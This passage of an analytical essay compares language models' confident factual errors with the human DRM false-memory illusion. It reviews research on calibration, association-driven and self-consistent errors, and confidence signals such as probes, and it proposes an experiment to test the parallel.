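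On the author-age task, Gemini 3.1 Pro was slightly more confident when it was wrong (−.14). That task is narrow, and guessing a stranger's age from their writing may be misleading in the same way as Koriat's deceptive questions. The portrait results are the best evidence of progress. Most models in the June 2026 group were overconfident, by up to 29 points, while the best of the July group were close to calibrated.

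Other tests give mixed results. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.6 clearly separated its right answers from its wrong ones, but newer models were not always better calibrated than older ones. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to estimate its chance of settling open conjectures in geometry before it tried them. The estimates had an AUROC of .71 over 87 problems, which is useful but far from reliable.

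### Errors with an association behind them

None of these figures shows why a model was sure of a wrong answer. Cheang and colleagues come closest to the DRM comparison because they separated errors that rest on an association from errors that do not. They gave Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B 12,293 unfinished sentences about the parents, spouses and birth dates of real people. Then they blocked attention from carrying information from the person's name to the point where the answer begins.

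Cheang and colleagues called a wrong answer associated if the model's output changed more than it did for the average correct answer, which meant that the wrong answer depended heavily on what the model had learned about that person. They called the other errors unassociated. Llama 3 8B gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated errors. The table shows the AUROC for telling each kind of error from correct answers. The internal probe is a small classifier trained on the model's internal activations.

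| Signal | Llama, associated errors | Llama, unassociated errors | Mistral, associated errors | Mistral, unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer | .49 | .86 | .46 | .89 |
| Agreement across five answers | .62 | .84 | .62 | .84 |
| Internal probe | .69 | .93 | .63 | .92 |

Both models assigned about as much probability to associated errors as to correct answers. Agreement and the probe were a little better at telling the two apart, but every signal was much better at detecting unassociated errors than associated ones.

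The word-list results show a similar pattern. If "sure" and "probably" count as two levels of confidence, the "old" answers in Roediger and McDermott's first experiment give an AUROC of .59 for telling studied words from lures, and above .9 for telling them from the other words that students wrongly accepted. A two-point scale is crude and the tasks are very different, so the closeness of the numbers means little. But in both cases confidence was a good guide to errors except those involving a strong association, where it was a poor one.

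Cheang and colleagues tested only small models on short unfinished sentences, and did not ask the models how confident they were. Their definition of associated errors also favours their conclusion to some extent. It covers errors that depend on the person's name in the way correct answers do, so it is less surprising that a probe of the model's internal activations confuses these errors with correct answers. But the definition doesn't require the answer's probability to be high, so the first row of the table is better evidence.

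### Can confidence expose an error that has the same source?

In the stronger-memory account of the DRM illusion, the memory strength that makes a person falsely recognize "sleep" as a word from the list also makes them sure of it. A model's answer probability has the same weakness. If a model wrongly answers "Chicago" because that answer has the highest probability, reading the same probability as confidence can't expose the error. Asking again does not help much, because each new answer is drawn from the same probabilities.

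Tan, Sun and colleagues tested this on what they call self-consistent errors, where 15 further answers all mean the same as the first wrong one. In *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025), they report that semantic entropy separated these errors from correct answers with an AUROC of only .36 to .54, compared with .82 to .92 for errors that varied. The low figures are largely a result of how the researchers selected the errors, since they required perfect agreement. The drop in other measures is more informative. The probability of the answer scored .46 to .63 on self-consistent errors, and asking the model whether its answer was true scored .53 to .75. Self-consistent errors did not become rarer as models grew from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, whereas errors that varied did.

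Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) accept this limit in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*. They want models to express uncertainty faithfully, so that "I am confident" means the model would probably give the same answer if asked again. This is close to Koriat's view of human confidence. A model would no longer sound sure of answers that change from one attempt to the next, but it would still sound sure of "Chicago" if it always gave that answer. Yona and colleagues call such cases "honest mistakes" and think only more knowledge can remove them.

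The argument fails if there is a second signal that the association affects less. People seem to have one, since they report less memory of the sound of lures than of words they heard, on average. Researchers have found several candidates in models:

- **Internal activations.** Cheang and colleagues' probe scored .69 on Llama's associated errors, where the answer's probability scored .49. Kim and colleagues also found that methods based on internal activations were better than methods based on the model's wording at detecting errors that persist however the question is phrased.
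- **The right answer's own probability.** According to *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026), instruction-tuned models still gave substantial probability to the correct concept in 16% to 47% of their hallucinations.
- **Who gave the answer.** *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that models were more confident in an answer when the conversation presented it as their own than when it came from the user. For some wrong answers, the model's confidence was close to 0 when the user gave the answer and as high as 60% when the model did.
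- **Another model.** Tan and colleagues trained a probe on a second model's activations as it read the first model's answer. Combining the two probes raised the AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B's self-consistent errors on science questions from .73 to .83, when the probes had learned from a different set of questions.

Using a second model is probably the most promising approach, because models often make different mistakes. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. Some of that gap must come from Llama being larger and knowing more. Even so, this differs from the DRM task, where asking a second student who heard the same list would help little, because most students accept the same lures. The 9.6% comes from a single pair of models, though, and models that learned from similar text might share errors on questions with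 a very common wrong answer.

These signals are all weaker than they may sound. An AUROC of .69 means the probe ranks a correct answer above an associated error about seven times in ten. Probes also need a set of answers already marked right or wrong, and in Tan and colleagues' tests they usually did worse on a new set of questions than on the one they were trained on. Some trace of the error remains despite the association, but it is too weak to rely on for a single answer.

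Letting a model say it doesn't know is an easier approach. Kim and colleagues asked two models each question in 30 paraphrases, with several instructions and temperature settings. When the instructions only asked for an answer, 36% of the errors were on questions that the models got wrong under every condition without ever expressing doubt. When one instruction also invited the model to say "I don't know", that share fell to 4%. The drop overstates the benefit, because a single expression of doubt under any condition removed a question from this group. Detectors based on uncertainty missed about half of the errors that remained, though this varied widely between the seven methods.

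### What can good average calibration hide?

Suppose a model assigns 90% confidence to each of 1,000 answers. It answers 94% of 950 ordinary questions correctly and 14% of 50 misleading ones, for a total of 893 + 7 = 900 correct answers. It is perfectly calibrated across all 1,000 answers, but that average doesn't reveal that it got 43 of the 50 misleading questions wrong.

A good average AUROC can also hide such a class of errors. Associated errors made up 16% of Llama 3 8B's errors in Cheang and colleagues' data. The AUROC for a mixture of errors is the weighted average of the AUROCs for each kind, so the probability of the answer would score about .16 × .49 + .84 × .86 = .80 over all the errors. That would look respectable, since Yona and colleagues report that published methods usually score between .70 and .85 on factual questions, but the measure does no better than chance on about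 one error in six.

In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) sorted model errors by whether the model had shown that it could give the correct answer and by how certain it was of the wrong one. In 9% to 43% of the errors, the model was certain of the wrong answer even though it had shown that it could give the correct one. Some methods that reduced hallucinations well on average failed disproportionately on these confident errors.

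When a model has good calibration but poor resolution, reducing its errors can also mean losing many correct answers. Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model with an error rate of 25% and an AUROC of .71. To reduce its error rate to 5% by declining the questions it was least sure of, it would have to give up 52% of its correct answers. With an AUROC of .85, it would still have to give up about 28%. GPT-5.6 Sol's results on portraits are a less extreme example of good calibration with poor resolution. Its average confidence matched its accuracy almost exactly but was only 8.5 points higher when it was right than when it was wrong.

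How much this matters depends on how common misleading questions are. If 200 of the 1,000 questions in the example were misleading, the model would be right 78% of the time while reporting 90% confidence, and its calibration would look poor. If only five were misleading, they would hardly affect a typical user. Similarly, in the word-list studies, the share of "sure old" answers that were correct depended on how many lures were on the test.

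The published rates do not settle the matter. Simhi and his colleagues' percentages come from questions and prompts they chose to study errors on known facts, and Cheang and colleagues' come from a database of people, most of whom few users would ask about. Cheang and colleagues did find that the type of error changes with a person's popularity, which they measured by visits to their Wikipedia page:

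| Popularity of the person | Correct | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest group | 5% | 1% | 94% |
| Highest group | 52% | 14% | 34% |

Associated errors made up about 29% of all errors for the best-known people, compared with about 1% for the least known. If people mostly ask about well-known subjects, a larger share of the errors they see will be associated errors, which confidence does not reveal. A larger model would get more of these questions right, but the study does not show how the mix of errors would change.

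### Is detail a sign that an answer is true?

The word-list studies suggest that detail is weak evidence that an answer is true, because people reported a good deal of it for words nobody had said. Detail helps only to the extent that it is more common in true answers than in false ones. Kim and colleagues point out that current models are fluent by default, so nearly every answer sounds plausible, right or wrong.

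Readers can still find detail convincing, whether the answer is right or wrong. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), people read answers from two older models, GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, with explanations that varied in length and in how sure they sounded. Longer explanations made people more confident that the answer was right, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This effect differs from the DRM illusion, which involves people's own memories rather than explanations they read.

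A model's wording is not much more informative. *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, 2026) collected 5,620 answers from five open models, some to clear questions and some to questions that left out what they referred to. Of the wrong answers, 75% contained no expression of doubt. Whether an answer contained one separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only .56.

There are two reasons not to dismiss detail altogether. First, readers in the experiment with longer explanations were sensibly less confident when an explanation said "I am not sure". Second, although models express doubt too rarely and at the wrong times, training can improve this. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) reports a model whose stated confidence averaged .93 for correct answers and .84 for wrong ones. After training, the gap ranged from about .16 to .36 across five sets of questions.

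A page number or the name of a court case is not evidence by itself, but a reader can look it up, unlike the remembered sound of a word. Asking a model for the same details several times might also expose some errors, since made-up details may change from one answer to the next. Repeated questioning would work best for errors that come from ignorance. If an association keeps producing the same wrong answer, it may also keep producing the same details.

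### Where the comparison breaks down

When a person wrongly accepts "sleep" as a word from the list, the experimenter can check the recording. When a model answers from training, there is no corresponding event to check. Training adjusted its parameters over a huge amount of text, and it did not learn where Obama was born at any single moment. A model might write that it remembers reading something, but it cannot recall an episode of reading it, so remember judgments have no clear counterpart. The closest parallel to the DRM tests is a model answering from a document in its prompt, because researchers can compare the answer with the document.

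The experimenter also knows that "sleep" was not on the tape, whereas a model's wrong answer may have appeared many times in its training text. Tan and colleagues suggest that common misconceptions in the training data may cause some self-consistent errors. A model that repeats a widespread myth is more like a student who correctly remembers a tape that contained a mistake. It will be confident and wrong, but it has not filled a gap by association.

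Another difference is that models also make errors out of plain ignorance, which accounts for most of the errors in Cheang and colleagues' data. A model that has learned nothing about an obscure person still produces a name for their father, and the name often changes between attempts. Cheang and colleagues found that in these cases models spread their probability over many possible answers, and agreement detected the errors fairly well (.84). Yona and colleagues cite a proof by Kalai and Vempala that even a calibrated model must hallucinate when it states facts that it could not infer from others. Such errors need no misleading association, so the DRM findings have little bearing on them.

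When a model gets a fact wrong that it has shown it can recall, a different human illusion may be a better comparison. Many people who are asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark answer "two", although they know it was Noah. Kim and colleagues use the name of this effect, the semantic illusion, for errors that a model corrects when someone rephrases the question. More than 60% of the errors they studied were of this kind. People in a DRM experiment may no longer have the correct answer in memory, and a different question cannot restore a faded memory of the tape.

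### An experiment that would test the parallel

A direct test would decide which questions are misleading before the model answers them, instead of sorting its errors afterwards. Researchers could begin as Deese did, by measuring association. They would ask a model many times to name a city it connects with a particular person, without mentioning birth, and record how often each city came up. They would then sort people into three groups:

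- **Misleading:** one city dominates, and the person was not born there.
- **Neutral:** no city dominates.
- **Helpful:** one city dominates, and the person was born there.

The groups should match in how well known the people are, since popularity affects both accuracy and the kind of error. The researchers would ask the model where each person was born and record each answer's probability, the model's stated confidence as a percentage, and the agreement across 15 further attempts. Separate questions would test whether the model has learned the right answer. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) uses a similar design, with questions that include a tempting wrong option and further questions about the facts that rule it out.

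The test mainly compares the confidence of wrong answers in the misleading and neutral groups. If the parallel with word lists holds, wrong answers to misleading questions should be nearly as confident as correct ones, with an AUROC of perhaps .5 to .6, and should recur in nearly every attempt. Wrong answers in the neutral group should be less confident and more varied, with an AUROC above .8. If wrong answers were equally confident in both groups, association would not explain their confidence. The test needs all three measures because a model that gives 95% confidence for almost every answer could produce that result on stated confidence alone.

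About 100 errors and 100 correct answers per group would be enough to tell an AUROC of .6 from one of .85, because the standard errors would be roughly .04 and .03. Large models make few mistakes about famous people, so finding that many errors could take thousands of questions.

Even matched groups contain different people, and something other than association might make one group harder. A second stage could therefore vary the strength of the association for the same question. Before asking where Obama was born, the researchers would show the model 0, 4 or 16 true sentences that suggest Chicago without naming it, such as sentences about Lake Michigan or the Illinois Senate. Equally long passages about Obama that suggest no city would serve as a control. This design follows the experiment in which people accepted more lures after 16 associates than after 4. If the extra sentences made the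 model both more likely to answer "Chicago" and more confident when it did, the association would be the cause.

A model with public training text would be the best to test first. Researchers could search the text for statements that give the wrong city as the person's birthplace, and leave out any question where they found them. Without that check, they could not tell whether an error came from association or was copied from the training text.
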